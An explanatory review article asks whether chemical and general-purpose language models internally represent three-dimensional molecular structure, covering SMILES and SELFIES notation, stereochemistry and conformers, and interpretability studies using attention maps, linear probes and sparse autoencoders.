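# Do language models internally represent three-dimensional molecular structure?

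## Molecular strings, molecular shape and what it means to represent one

Much of a molecule's behaviour depends on how its atoms are arranged in space. A receptor in the nose can respond differently to a molecule and to its mirror image. For example, the two mirror-image forms of carvone smell of spearmint and of caraway. Language models are neural networks that learn by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of text, and their training data mostly represents molecules as names, passages of prose or short strings of characters such as `CCO`, which stands for ethanol. These strings specify a molecule's atoms and bonds but not the atoms' coordinates.

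Models trained on such lines nevertheless predict properties that depend on shape, and chatbots answer questions about handedness. The models may have learned, from text alone, to represent the three-dimensional structure of molecules internally. Or they may rely on regularities in the strings, since counting the bonds in a string reveals a good deal about a molecule's shape. The difference matters to chemists who choose modelling tools, and to people who forecast dangerous chemistry capabilities and choose the tests for them. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a careful look at what the strings already contain.

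### Three layers of structure

Chemists describe molecular structure in layers. *Representing Molecules with Algebraic Data Types* (Goldstein and March, 2025) uses three, following Dietz. Constitution is which atoms bond to which and how they share electrons. Configuration is the discrete arrangement in space that a molecule normally keeps unless bonds break. Conformation is the remaining continuous geometry, mainly the twists about single bonds.

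Configuration arises most often at a carbon atom bonded to four different groups. The groups sit roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron and can be arranged in two ways. Such a carbon is called a stereocentre, and a molecule with one stereocentre has two forms, called enantiomers, which are mirror images that no rotation can superimpose. Double bonds can also create configuration because they resist twisting. In 1,2-difluoroethene, for example, the two fluorines lie either on the same side of the double bond or on opposite sides. Most single bonds rotate easily, so one molecule passes through many shapes. The stable shapes, which are at local energy minima, are its conformers.

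The difference between configuration and conformation is how long each lasts. According to Imperial College London's *Conformations of Saturated, Straight-Chain Hydrocarbons*, the conformers of butane interconvert about 10¹⁰ times per second at room temperature and about 10⁵ times per second even at 100 K. Configurations, by contrast, have very long half-lives.

Some molecules fall near the border. In atropisomers, bulky groups slow rotation about a single bond enough for chemists to isolate the separate shapes; the usual threshold is a half-life of about 1,000 seconds. Conversely, a nitrogen atom with three different groups looks like a stereocentre on paper, but in most molecules it turns inside out too fast to keep a handedness. RDKit (2025), a widely used open-source software toolkit for handling molecules, discards a handedness mark on such a nitrogen unless the atom is in a three-membered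 ring or at a bridgehead.

### What a SMILES string contains

SMILES, the Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System, is a set of rules for writing a molecule's structure as one line of text. Weininger set them out in the 1980s in *SMILES, a Chemical Language and Information System*. Each atom other than hydrogen appears as its symbol, and atoms written next to each other are joined by a single bond unless `=` or `#` marks a double or triple one. Parentheses enclose side branches. To write a ring, one breaks a bond and puts the same digit after the two atoms it joined, so cyclohexane is `C1CCCCC1`. Lower-case letters mark aromatic atoms, as in benzene, `c1ccccc1`. Hydrogens are usually left out because they can be inferred from each element's normal valence.

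A writer may start at any atom and take the branches in any order. `CCO`, `OCC` and `C(O)C` are equally correct strings for ethanol. Software can use a fixed procedure to choose one canonical string for each molecule.

The manual chapter *SMILES*, from Daylight, the company that developed the notation commercially, describes the representation of a molecule as "a graph with optional chiral indications". The graph's nodes are atoms and its edges are bonds. Slashes give the configuration of double bonds, so `F/C=C/F` puts the two fluorines on opposite sides and `F/C=C\F` puts them on the same side. The chiral tokens `@` and `@@` give the configuration of stereocentres. All these marks are optional, and a missing mark leaves the configuration unspecified. According to the manual, this is allowed because the handedness of many recorded molecules has not been fully worked out. Large databases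 used to train models will therefore contain many strings that don't specify configuration.

SMILES has no notation for conformation. The *OpenSMILES specification* (James, 2007), the community's open definition of the language, lists several things a string cannot encode, including the handedness of a helix, rotations blocked by bulky groups, and the shape of a folded protein. A string also omits the torsion angles about single bonds. Goldstein and March consider this a serious gap for tasks such as modelling how a drug sits in a protein.

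### L-alanine, written two ways

The same molecule can be written with either `@` or `@@`, so the tokens don't mean "left-handed" and "right-handed". Take the amino acid L-alanine, whose central carbon has four different neighbours: the nitrogen of an amino group, a hydrogen, a methyl group (CH₃) and a carboxyl group (COOH). L-alanine can be correctly written as `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O`, which uses `@@`, or as `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O`, which uses `@`.

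Daylight's *SMILES Tutorial* defines the token by the view toward the stereocentre from the neighbour written first. If the other three neighbours run anticlockwise in the order written, the token is `@`; if they run clockwise, it is `@@`. A hydrogen inside the brackets counts in the order where it appears. The order in the first string is therefore nitrogen, hydrogen, methyl, carboxyl, and from the nitrogen the other three run clockwise. The second string swaps nitrogen and methyl, so its order is methyl, hydrogen, nitrogen, carboxyl. Swapping any two neighbours in the list reverses the sense of rotation, so the token must flip for the molecule to stay the same.

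Chemists have a separate label for handedness, R or S. Depth-First's *Stereochemistry and Atom Parity in SMILES* (2020) compares the two systems. SMILES orders the stereocentre's neighbours by their place in the string, while the R/S system ranks them by the Cahn-Ingold-Prelog rules. Viewed with the lowest-ranked neighbour pointing away, the stereocentre is R if the other three run clockwise from highest to lowest rank, and S if they run anticlockwise.

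1. Rank the neighbours. Nitrogen has the highest atomic number and comes first; hydrogen comes last. Methyl and carboxyl both attach through a carbon, so the rules compare the atoms one step further out. Methyl has three hydrogens there. Carboxyl has three oxygens, since the double-bonded one counts twice. The ranking is nitrogen, carboxyl, methyl, hydrogen.
2. Read the string. In `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O`, looking from nitrogen, the sequence hydrogen, methyl, carboxyl runs clockwise.
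3. Exchange nitrogen and hydrogen, so that the view is from hydrogen. The sequence nitrogen, methyl, carboxyl runs anticlockwise.
4. Exchange methyl and carboxyl to match the ranking. From hydrogen, the sequence nitrogen, carboxyl, methyl runs clockwise.
5. Move to the other side, because the rule wants hydrogen at the back. The same sequence now runs anticlockwise, and the label is S.

The same answer can be found without a picture by counting the pairwise swaps needed to turn the written order into the ranked order, highest first. An odd number of swaps changes `@` to `@@` or vice versa, and an even number leaves the token unchanged. A resulting `@@` corresponds to R and a resulting `@` to S.

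| String | Neighbours in written order | Token | Exchanges to ranked order | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` | N, H, CH₃, COOH | `@@` | 1 | S (L-alanine) |
| `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` | CH₃, H, N, COOH | `@` | 2 | S (L-alanine) |
| `N[C@H](C(=O)O)C` | N, H, COOH, CH₃ | `@` | 2 | S (L-alanine) |
| `N[C@H](C)C(=O)O` | N, H, CH₃, COOH | `@` | 1 | R (D-alanine) |

The bottom two strings both begin `N[C@H](C`, and they describe mirror images.

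The token therefore encodes the parity of a permutation, which is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to get from one order to another. Four neighbours have 24 possible orders, and for a given enantiomer, 12 of them take `@` and the other 12 take `@@`. James lists ten equivalent strings for a single stereocentre, six with one token and four with the other. If people wrote strings in random order, the token alone would carry no information about handedness, though the token and the order together determine it completely.

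Geometry gives the same result. Let r₁ to r₄ be the positions of the neighbours in written order, and take the signed volume V = (r₁ − r₄) · ((r₂ − r₄) × (r₃ − r₄)). In right-handed axes, V is positive for `@` and negative for `@@`. Swapping any two neighbours or reflecting the molecule reverses the sign of V. RDKit also stores chirality relative to the order of the neighbours. For the string `C[C@](C(=O)O)(CCC)CC`, it stores an ordered list of neighbours (atoms 0, 2, 5 and 8) and a "counter-clockwise" flag.

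R/S labels also depend on a convention for ranking the groups around the stereocenter. Replacing one hydrogen of L-alanine's methyl group with SH gives L-cysteine, `N[C@@H](CS)C(=O)O`. The `@@` token and the spatial arrangement of the corresponding groups stay the same, but the label changes from S to R because sulfur outranks oxygen, which places the side chain above the carboxyl group.

A program can assign R and S without coordinates, by ranking neighbours and counting exchanges. A language model that labels stereocentres correctly may be doing something similar, or it may have memorised common cases. Memorisation could produce many correct labels, since the amino acids in proteins nearly all share one handedness and databases tend to write them in a few standard ways. Correct labels on familiar strings are therefore weak evidence of spatial understanding.

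### SELFIES

Most sequences of SMILES characters are invalid, which is a practical drawback for machine learning. For example, `C(CC` lacks a closing bracket, and `CO=C` gives an oxygen three bonds. Krenn and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)*, designed a notation in which every string is valid. Krenn and colleagues (2022), in *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations*, compare a SELFIES string to a small program that builds a valid bond graph when it runs.

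Lo, Pollice and colleagues (2023) explain the mechanism in *Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedding Strings (SELFIES) library*. Each symbol selects the next building step, while the decoder tracks how many more bonds the last atom can make. Given `[=C][O][#C][F][C]`, the decoder places a carbon, then an oxygen, which has one bond left. The next symbol specifies a triple bond, so the decoder downgrades it to a single bond and places the carbon. Fluorine comes next and uses its only bond, so the decoder drops the final symbol. The result is `COCF`, a valid molecule.

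SELFIES marks handedness as SMILES does, with `@` and `@@`, though Goldstein and March report that some forms produce decoding errors. L-alanine becomes `[N][C@@H1][Branch1][C][C][C][=Branch1][C][=O][O]`, where the meaning of `@@` still depends on the order of the neighbours. That order is, if anything, harder to see than in SMILES, because the decoder reads the first of the three consecutive `[C]` symbols as a number, the length of the branch. The second is the methyl carbon and the third is the carboxyl carbon. A model trained on SELFIES does not have to learn the grammar of valid strings, but it must recover both the graph and the parity from a more indirect code.

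### How much shape follows from the bonds

Neither notation includes coordinates, but a bond graph still constrains shape tightly. A single bond between two carbons in a simple chain is about 1.53 Å long (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the angle between two such bonds is about 112°. The distance between atoms one bond apart is therefore nearly fixed, as is the distance between atoms two bonds apart, which is 2 × 1.53 × sin 56° ≈ 2.54 Å. The distance between atoms three bonds apart can vary more, because it depends on the torsion angle, which is the twist about the middle bond.

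Butane, `CCCC`, is the simplest carbon chain with this freedom. If b is the bond length, θ the bond angle and ω the torsion angle, the distance d between the end carbons satisfies

d² = b² × ((1 − 2 cos θ)² + 2 sin²θ × (1 − cos ω)).

The chain has a fully stretched conformer, called anti, with ω = 180° and its ends 3.90 Å apart. It also has two bent ones, called gauche, with ω near +60° and −60° and the ends about 3.03 Å apart.

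How often each form occurs depends on its energy. Teaching notes from Oregon State University put a gauche form about 0.9 kcal/mol above anti. In thermal equilibrium, a conformer of energy E has a Boltzmann weight proportional to e^(−E/RT), where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At 298 K, RT is 0.592 kcal/mol, so each gauche form has a weight of e^(−0.9/0.592) ≈ 0.219 relative to anti. There are two gauche forms, so the share of anti is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.219), or about 70%. The Oregon notes give 82% because they include only one gauche form. Imperial College London includes both and gives 69% anti and 31% gauche.

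The energy gap is the less certain part of this calculation. *Benchmarking Experimental and Computational Thermochemical Data* (Barna and colleagues, 2012) reports a computed enthalpy difference of 0.647 kcal/mol at 298.15 K, for which the same formula gives a proportion of the anti form nearer 60%. Packing in a liquid also shifts the balance towards the bent forms.

At a given temperature and in a given environment, the string `CCCC` determines a distribution of shapes rather than a single shape, because physics determines the energy of every arrangement of those atoms. A model that reads only the string can at best represent that distribution. Specifying which conformer a particular butane molecule occupies at a given moment takes about 1.2 bits of information. The string doesn't contain that information, so no analysis of the model's internals could find it.

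A predictor with no spatial representation could count the bonds between two carbons in butane and return the average distance for that count, which is 1.53 Å for one bond, 2.54 Å for two, and 0.70 × 3.90 + 0.30 × 3.03 ≈ 3.64 Å for three. The last figure matches no conformer of butane. But only one of the molecule's six carbon-carbon distances varies much, and if we treat each conformer as rigid, this predictor accounts for about 96% of the variance in distance across all pairs and conformers. We should therefore expect a strong correlation between a model's internals and real interatomic distances even if the model represents only the bond graph.

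The bond graph is therefore the null hypothesis for any claim about spatial representation. Under this hypothesis, the model represents atoms, bonds and stereochemical marks as symbols, perhaps with typical distances attached, and any geometry a researcher finds in the model follows from these. To reject it, a study has to test cases where bond counts predict distances poorly, such as long chains. According to Imperial College London, by about 17 carbons the most stable shape of a straight-chain hydrocarbon is a hairpin, because the two halves attract each other. The ends are then close together in space despite being 16 bonds apart, so a predictor that had learned average distances from short chains would badly misjudge the distance between them.

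In principle, a molecule's string fully determines its distribution of shapes. Even a full quantum-chemical calculation works from the graph, so no experiment can rule out every graph-based predictor. The useful comparison is with predictors that need little computation and use bond counts, atom types and ring membership. If distances between atoms predicted from a model's internals are more accurate than theirs, on molecules that neither has seen, the model has learned something about what makes molecules fold and bend.

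Interatomic distances also cannot determine a molecule's handedness, because enantiomers in matching conformations have identical distances between all corresponding pairs of atoms. In *Monroe*, Banaszewski and Fitzgibbon (2026) faced this problem when building a model for drug-discovery data. The model's encoder takes in bond lengths and graph features, which reflection leaves unchanged, so enantiomers could produce the same input. To distinguish them, Banaszewski and Fitzgibbon added edges to the graph that mark R and S configurations. A model could likewise represent interatomic distances accurately but not handedness, or the reverse, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other.

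### Chemical and general-purpose language models

The research covers two kinds of model, which provide different kinds of evidence. One kind, chemical language models such as ChemBERTa and MoLFormer, trains mainly on molecular strings. ChemBERTa learned from 77 million SMILES strings in the public database PubChem (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A systematic review of molecular representation learning foundation models*). Training hides some of the tokens, the pieces into which software cuts a string, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. If a model trains only on strings, researchers can be sure that any geometry in it came from strings.

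Song and colleagues note that software can convert SMILES strings into graphs, so a collection of SMILES is in effect a collection of graphs. Coordinates are much scarcer. Their survey lists about 980 million molecules for ZINC15, a collection of SMILES strings, and 4 million for Molecule3D, one of the larger sets with coordinates. They also say that training a model to predict hidden tokens fails to capture spatial features effectively. As a general claim, this goes further than their argument supports, and the studies of model internals test it directly.

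General-purpose language models such as GPT, Claude and Qwen train on broad text that includes SMILES strings, textbooks, journal articles and quite possibly files of atomic coordinates. Developers rarely publish a full inventory of this text, so success with such a model is poor evidence about what a model can learn from strings alone. These models can also reason in words before they answer, and many deployments let them run programs like RDKit. A correct R label might come from a written-out ranking and a count of exchanges, as in the derivation for alanine. In that case the work is in the text, where anyone can check it, and the activations may hold no geometry. General-purpose models still matter most for forecasting what AI systems can do, however they get their answers.

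### Three claims the evidence can support

"The model represents three-dimensional structure" can mean several things. The weakest is that a researcher can decode spatial information from the model. Researchers usually test this by training a probe, a simple predictor, to recover a property such as a distance or an R/S label from the model's activations or its embedding of a whole molecule. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model links one token to another, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, can also provide evidence about this claim. When a probe succeeds, the information is available at that point in the network. But it may be available only because the model encodes the bond graph, and a powerful enough probe may compute the geometry itself. These results need a comparison with a predictor that works from the bond graph, and preferably also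 with the same probe on an untrained model.

To show that the model also uses the information, researchers have to intervene, because correlations cannot establish use. In ablation experiments, they remove something, such as the chiral tokens in the training strings, and measure what gets worse. They can also alter an activation inside a trained model and observe the effect on its output. Training experiments also show how readily models learn chiral tokens.

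The alanine example suggests two further tests that need no access to the model's internals. Rewriting a string in another valid order doesn't change the molecule, so the model's prediction should stay the same even if the chirality token flips. Flipping the token while keeping the order produces the opposite configuration, so any prediction that depends on handedness should change. A model might fail both tests even if a probe can easily read the R/S label from its activations. It might also pass both by handling parity symbolically, much as RDKit does, without representing anything like coordinates. Comparisons with models that receive coordinates, including equivariant models, whose outputs rotate with the molecule, give an indirect measure of how much usable information the string-based models lack.

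The most demanding claim is that the model can produce or judge geometry. Tests of this claim ask a model to write coordinates for a molecule or to pick the most stable of several conformers. In the conformer task, the prompt includes the coordinates, so the model has to assess shapes but need not infer them from a string. Question benchmarks on SMILES and SELFIES are harder to classify because some items call for spatial reasoning, while a model can answer others by applying ranking rules or from recall.

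The architecture of language models does not prevent them from learning three-dimensional structure. In *Language models can generate molecules, materials, and protein binding sites*, Flam-Shepherd and Aspuru-Guzik (2023) trained an unmodified language model on the text of coordinate files, with each atom written as an element and three numbers. They randomly rotated the training structures because nothing in the model's design treats a rotated molecule as the same molecule. Of 10,000 generated molecules, 98.5% were valid by a check that infers bonds from atomic positions, compared with 77.5% for a diffusion model designed for three-dimensional structures. But the training coordinates came from RDKit's conformer generator, and most of the model's structures differed from RDKit's versions of the same molecules by a root-mean-square deviation of 1 to 2 Å. The model also learned geometry from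 text that contained coordinates, which a model trained on SMILES does not see. A general-purpose model that writes good coordinates may be using typical bond lengths and angles learned from coordinate files, without using that knowledge when it predicts how the same molecule will behave.

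## Attention maps, probes and sparse autoencoders

The claim that a model can learn spatial relations from SMILES strings alone goes back largely to IBM's MoLFormer. Ross, Belgodere and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Chemical Language Representations Capture Molecular Structure and Properties*, trained it to fill in hidden tokens in 1.1 billion strings from PubChem and ZINC. They compared its attention weights with the distances between atoms and concluded that it captured relations "even beyond the 2D topology" (the bond graph). Researchers have since examined chemical language models with better tools, but have mostly looked for substructures and grammar rather than geometry.

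### Attention maps and interatomic distances

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer it updates each list with a weighted average of information from the other tokens. The weights are the attention, and each layer computes several sets of them in parallel, one per attention head. Comparing attention with molecular shape takes three steps:

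1. Feed a SMILES string to the model, record the attention weights in one layer and average them over the heads. This gives one number for each pair of atoms.
2. Take the coordinates of the same molecule from a database and compute the distance between each pair.
3. Measure how similar the two sets of numbers are. Ross and colleagues used cosine similarity, Σad / (√Σa² × √Σd²), where a is the attention weight for a pair of atoms and d is their distance.

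They did this for 7,806 molecules from QM9, a collection of small molecules with computed geometries and at most nine heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms. They split the pairs into three distance bands.

| Distance band | Pairs of carbons in a simple chain | Similarity across MoLFormer's layers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 Å | One bond apart | 0.59–0.60 |
| 2 to 4 Å | Two or three bonds apart | 0.72–0.73 |
| 4 to 10 Å | Mostly four or more bonds apart | 0.21 |

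The bands largely group atom pairs by how many bonds separate them. Even butane's end carbons, three bonds apart, stay within 4 Å in every conformer. A model that represented only the bond graph could do well in the first two bands. Conformation matters most beyond 4 Å, where the similarity is weakest.

The figures are also hard to interpret without a baseline, because attention weights and distances are never negative, and unrelated sets of non-negative numbers can have a high cosine similarity. A correlation avoids this problem by first subtracting the average from each set, so unrelated sets score about zero. One of the two molecules whose attention maps Ross and colleagues illustrate is 2,3-dimethylbutan-2-ol, `CC(C)C(C)(C)O`. Its seven heavy atoms form 21 pairs, of which 6 are one bond apart, 9 are two bonds apart and 6 are three bonds apart. An attention map with equal weights for all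 21 pairs would contain no information about the molecule. If the comparison sets distances outside the band to zero, this flat map scores √(6/21) ≈ 0.53 in the short band and, with butane's distances, about 0.83 in the medium band. If the comparison leaves out the pairs outside the band, the flat map scores above 0.98 in both. MoLFormer's averages of 0.60 and 0.73 are not clearly better than the flat map's scores.

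The low figure at long range is ambiguous for the same reason. When distances outside the band are set to zero, a uniform attention map scores roughly the square root of the share of atom pairs in the band. A similarity of 0.21 could therefore mean only that about 4% of the pairs in these small molecules are more than 4 Å apart. An untrained copy of MoLFormer or a table of bond counts would have provided the missing baseline.

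Other details in the paper also weaken the spatial interpretation. In the medium band, the similarity is 0.729 in layer 1 and 0.730 in layer 11, although the model can have computed little about a molecule's structure by layer 1. From layer 9 upward, most of the attention goes to closing parentheses. Ross and colleagues chose the two illustrated molecules for their high similarity in the medium band, and neither contains two heavy atoms more than three bonds apart. They also trained a version with a different attention mechanism. Its similarities were nearly the same, but without fine-tuning it predicted QM9 properties much less accurately, so the similarity does not seem to track anything necessary for prediction.

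There is better evidence that attention follows the bond graph. *Infusing Linguistic Knowledge of SMILES into Chemical Language Models* (2022) describes heads that link the two ends of a ring closure, and others that skip over a parenthesised branch to connect the atoms on either side. Some authors call this geometry. *Generative Chemical Transformer* (Kim, Na and Lee, 2021) describes learning "geometric structures", but illustrates the idea with atoms that are close in the bond graph and far apart in the string. The model's training data had no stereochemical marks, so it could not have learned handedness (chirality). A later study, *From Syntax to Semantics* (2026), examines how chirality emerges in SMILES translation models.

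Even a clear attention pattern may have little effect on what a model does. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, tested this on a 25-million-parameter model that writes SMILES strings. One head put 30.7% of its attention on the correct opening digit whenever the model closed a ring. When they disabled it, 79.6% of the generated strings were valid, compared with an average of 90.3% when they disabled heads at random. Disabling another head cut validity to 25.4%, even though that head put only 3.3% of its attention on the digit and would have looked less important on an attention map.

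### Linear probes and their baselines

With a probe, researchers can choose a property and test directly whether the activations predict it.

1. Freeze the model, run thousands of molecules through it and record the activations at one layer, as one list of numbers h for each molecule or token.
2. Label the molecules with the property, such as whether they contain an amide group.
3. Fit a linear formula, ŷ = w · h + b, choosing w and b to minimise the error on the training molecules. Ridge regression, a common version, also penalises large values in w.
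4. Test the formula on new molecules, and repeat for the other layers.

Researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible probe may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, found this problem in models that take coordinates as input. Steier wanted to separate geometric information from composition, meaning the elements in a molecule and their proportions. Composition alone accounts for about 87% of the variance in polarizability across QM9, so a probe can predict such a property well without any geometry. Steier therefore fitted a linear regression of the activations on composition and kept only the residuals, the part that composition did not explain. The residuals should contain no information about average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. Yet a flexible probe built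 from decision trees explained 68% to 95% of the variance in average atomic mass, because it reconstructed what the regression had removed.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 for research on ordinary language, help to catch such errors. The experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorising. If the probe does about as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

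A probe can recover simple features of a string even from an untrained network, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. The probe's accuracy therefore reflects training only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy on an untrained copy of the same network.

Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, show how much this baseline matters. They fitted linear probes for 78 substructures, such as amides, phenols and several kinds of ring, to six untrained models and eight pre-trained ones, including MoLFormer and several versions of ChemBERTa. Each probe used the activations of a special token that summarises the string to predict whether the molecule contained a given substructure.

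Pre-training generally made the substructures easier to detect, mainly in the upper layers, with large gains for carboxylic acids, phenols, amides and ketones. Rings were an exception, since probes detected them well in the first layer of the untrained networks, and training sometimes made them slightly harder to detect. A probe can detect an aromatic ring from a lower-case `c` alone. Without the untrained networks for comparison, the high scores for rings would have looked like evidence of learned chemistry. Probes for geometry could easily mislead in the same way. For example, aromatic rings are flat, so a probe for flatness could rely on the same lower-case letters.

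Karnysheva and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to predict solubility in water and lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat-like solvents. Detectability changed more for the substructures that chemists consider relevant to these properties than for the rest. For example, carboxylic acids, which lower lipophilicity, mostly became easier to detect after fine-tuning for that property. Changes during fine-tuning were smaller than those during pre-training. The researchers also gave models extra training on molecules that contained poorly detected substructures. This made the substructures easier to detect but did not necessarily improve the predictions of lipophilicity.

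These targets are all features of the bond graph. Docking scores relate more closely to shape, since docking software fits a three-dimensional model of a molecule into a protein's binding site and estimates how strongly it binds. Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) included docking scores among the 36 properties they probed in models with 500,000 to 1 billion parameters (*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*). Linear probes explained 68% of the variance in docking scores in the smallest model and 82% in the largest.

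Predicting docking scores doesn't require a representation of shape. Larger molecules tend to get better scores because they make more contacts with the protein, and a probe can estimate size from the length of a string. The high score of the smallest model suggests that simple features account for much of the result. Testing whether shape explains any of the rest would require a comparison with a bond-graph predictor. The extra information in the larger models also didn't lead to clearly better designs. When Balaji and colleagues trained the models to generate molecules that dock well, the total score over five protein targets was −65.8 kcal/mol at 5 million parameters and −66.2 at 1 billion, where lower is better.

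Linear probes can also miss information, so a failed probe for geometry would not show that the geometry is absent. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) reports tests of linear probes on Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, for lipophilicity and polar surface area (how much of a molecule's surface is polar). When prompted for the same properties, the model ranked molecules much more accurately than the probes did. The activations may have held the information in a non-linear form, or the model may have worked out the answer as it wrote.

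The strongest probe result on a string model concerns valence, and its strength comes from an intervention on the model's activations. Varadi and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict how many more bonds an atom can form, and it was right 99.1% of the time. When they pushed the activations further along the direction defined by the probe's weights, the model gave less probability to single bonds and more to double and triple ones. This shift matches what chemistry predicts, though it seldom changed the most likely token. The model evidently tracks how many bonds an atom can still form and uses that information, and no one has shown as much for distances.

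### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into features without labels, and the researcher interprets them afterwards. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, applied one to the public version of MoLFormer, which IBM trained on about a tenth of the full data. They proceeded as follows:

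1. They ran about 2.2 million SMILES strings through the model and recorded the activations x, a list of 768 numbers per token, at five layers.
2. For each layer they trained a small network to turn x into a list of 3,072 features, z = TopK(W₁x + b₁). TopK keeps the 128 largest values and sets the others to zero.
3. The same network rebuilds the activations from the features, x̂ = W₂z + b₂, and training minimises the squared error between x and x̂. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to something specific.
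4. They checked which tokens activate each feature, and compared these with nearly 5,000 chemical patterns. A feature counted as a match if it reached an F1 score of 0.5, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

Many features in the early layers track position. One in layer 1 responds more strongly to a carbon token the closer it is to the end of the string, regardless of the carbon's chemical surroundings. Later layers have fewer position features, and more of their features, especially in layers 6 and 9, respond to an atom within a particular substructure. The model seems to reuse these features. An amide activates features for C=O and C–N, while a carboxylic acid activates the same C=O feature and one for C–O. Features for whole substructures show no clear trend across layers. Kenneth and colleagues suggest that the model may learn the syntactic contexts of SMILES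 rather than every structural context.

The search could not have identified a feature for distance or torsion because its patterns are written in SMARTS, a query language that describes atoms, bonds and rings but not coordinates. If MoLFormer has a feature for folded chains, it would be among the many left uninterpreted. Finding it would require comparing each feature with computed geometries.

Kenneth and colleagues also compared how the features respond to two kinds of altered string. They rewrote the string for each of 20,000 molecules in up to five other valid ways, then made a second set by introducing errors such as a missing parenthesis or an atom with too many bonds. The valid rewrites disturbed the features more than the invalid strings did. The largest shifts in the early layers were in position features, and the disturbance appeared to spread from there to later layers.

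The comparison is uneven, so it doesn't establish that MoLFormer is more sensitive to spelling than to chemistry. The invalid strings contained one, two or four errors, so most of the text stayed in place. For example, dropping a parenthesis from `CC(C)O` gives `CCC)O`. A valid rewrite can start from another atom and reorder everything, as in `OC(C)C`. MoLFormer also trained only on canonical strings, so the rewrites were unfamiliar. The experiment still shows that MoLFormer's internal representation depends heavily on how a molecule is written, which fits poorly with the idea of a stable internal shape.

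Varadi and colleagues found a different pattern in their own model. When they rewrote a string, the active features in the earliest layers stayed almost the same, with an average overlap of about 0.97, and the differences grew in deeper layers. MoLFormer processes the whole string at once, while their model generates it from left to right. Neither model's later layers reach a representation that is independent of the written order.

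Sparse autoencoders also let researchers change a feature and see how the model's output changes. Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SMI-TED, a model that compresses a SMILES string into a single list of numbers and can reconstruct the string from it. The best feature for nitrate groups had a perfect F1 score of 1.000, while the best single neuron scored 0.056. When the researchers set a feature for carbonyl groups to zero, the model reconstructed a molecule without the carbonyl and with the rest of the scaffold intact.

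One of their features responds to three compounds that act on opioid receptors, although the structural formula of one looks quite different from those of the other two. Binding to a receptor depends on a molecule's shape, so the feature may represent shape as well as the bond graph. It could also represent a combination of atoms and bonds that the three compounds share. The pattern could even be chance, since the autoencoder has 6,144 features and three molecules are a very small sample. Cohen and colleagues did not compare the compounds' conformations.

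### Brackets, rings and valence

A SMILES string is valid only if its brackets balance, its ring digits pair up and no atom has too many bonds. *SMolLM* (Jindal and Ju, 2026) studies how a transformer with only 53,000 parameters meets these requirements. The model has a single block that runs eight times for each token with the same weights, so differences between passes reflect different stages of the computation. About 95% of the strings the model generates are valid.

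The model deals with brackets first, then rings, then valence. Jindal and Ju trained versions of a somewhat larger model, with 206,000 parameters, with different numbers of passes. With one pass, 23% of the strings failed on brackets, 13% on rings and 31% on valence. With two passes, the figures fell to 1.3%, 1.9% and 6.2%, and with eight passes to 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.0%. They also read out the answer of one trained eight-pass model after each pass. Bracket errors fell below 5% at the third pass, ring errors at the fifth and valence errors at the sixth.

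Linear probes on the 53,000-parameter model agree with this order for brackets and rings. Their accuracy peaks after pass 3 for the number of open brackets and after pass 5 for which rings are open. Jindal and Ju did not report a probe for valence, so only the error counts indicate that it comes last.

This is the order of steps in a computation, not the order in which the model learned them. Balaji and colleagues studied the order of learning by tracking probes during training. A probe that distinguishes valid strings from corrupted ones reached 90% of its eventual improvement after 0.1 training tokens per parameter. Probes for docking scores took a median of 0.6, and probes for physical and chemical properties such as molecular weight took 1.5.

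None of the three validity checks involves geometry. Brackets and ring digits follow rules of grammar, and checking valence requires only counting bonds. If 53,000 parameters are enough to write valid SMILES, a model's ability to do so is no evidence that it represents molecular shape.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have probed a model trained on molecular strings for distances, torsion angles or handedness and compared the results with those of a predictor that uses only the bond graph. The methods for such a study exist, but the main difficulty is choosing targets that cannot be predicted from the bond graph alone.

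For distances, that means atoms at least four bonds apart in flexible molecules. A string corresponds to a distribution of shapes, so the target should be an average over conformers, weighted by how often each occurs at a stated temperature and in a stated solvent. Torsion angles are a more direct target. *Auto-Encoding Molecular Conformations* (2021) describes a conformation by its bond lengths, bond angles and torsions, of which only the torsions vary much between conformers. A probe should predict the average cosine and sine of each torsion rather than the angle itself, because −180° and 180° are the same angle. For butane, with 70% of molecules in the anti form and 30% in the gauche forms, the average cosine is about −0.55. The average sine is zero because the two gauche forms are mirror images and equally common.

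The controls follow from the errors described above:

| What else could explain a good score | Control |
|---|---|
| Bond counts, atom types, ring membership and stereochemical marks | Train a simple predictor on these features and count only the probe's improvement over it |
| Information that survives in any network | Fit the same probe to an untrained copy |
| Memorisation by the probe | Fit the same probe to arbitrary labels |
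| Recall of familiar molecules | Test on molecular frameworks absent from the probe's training set |

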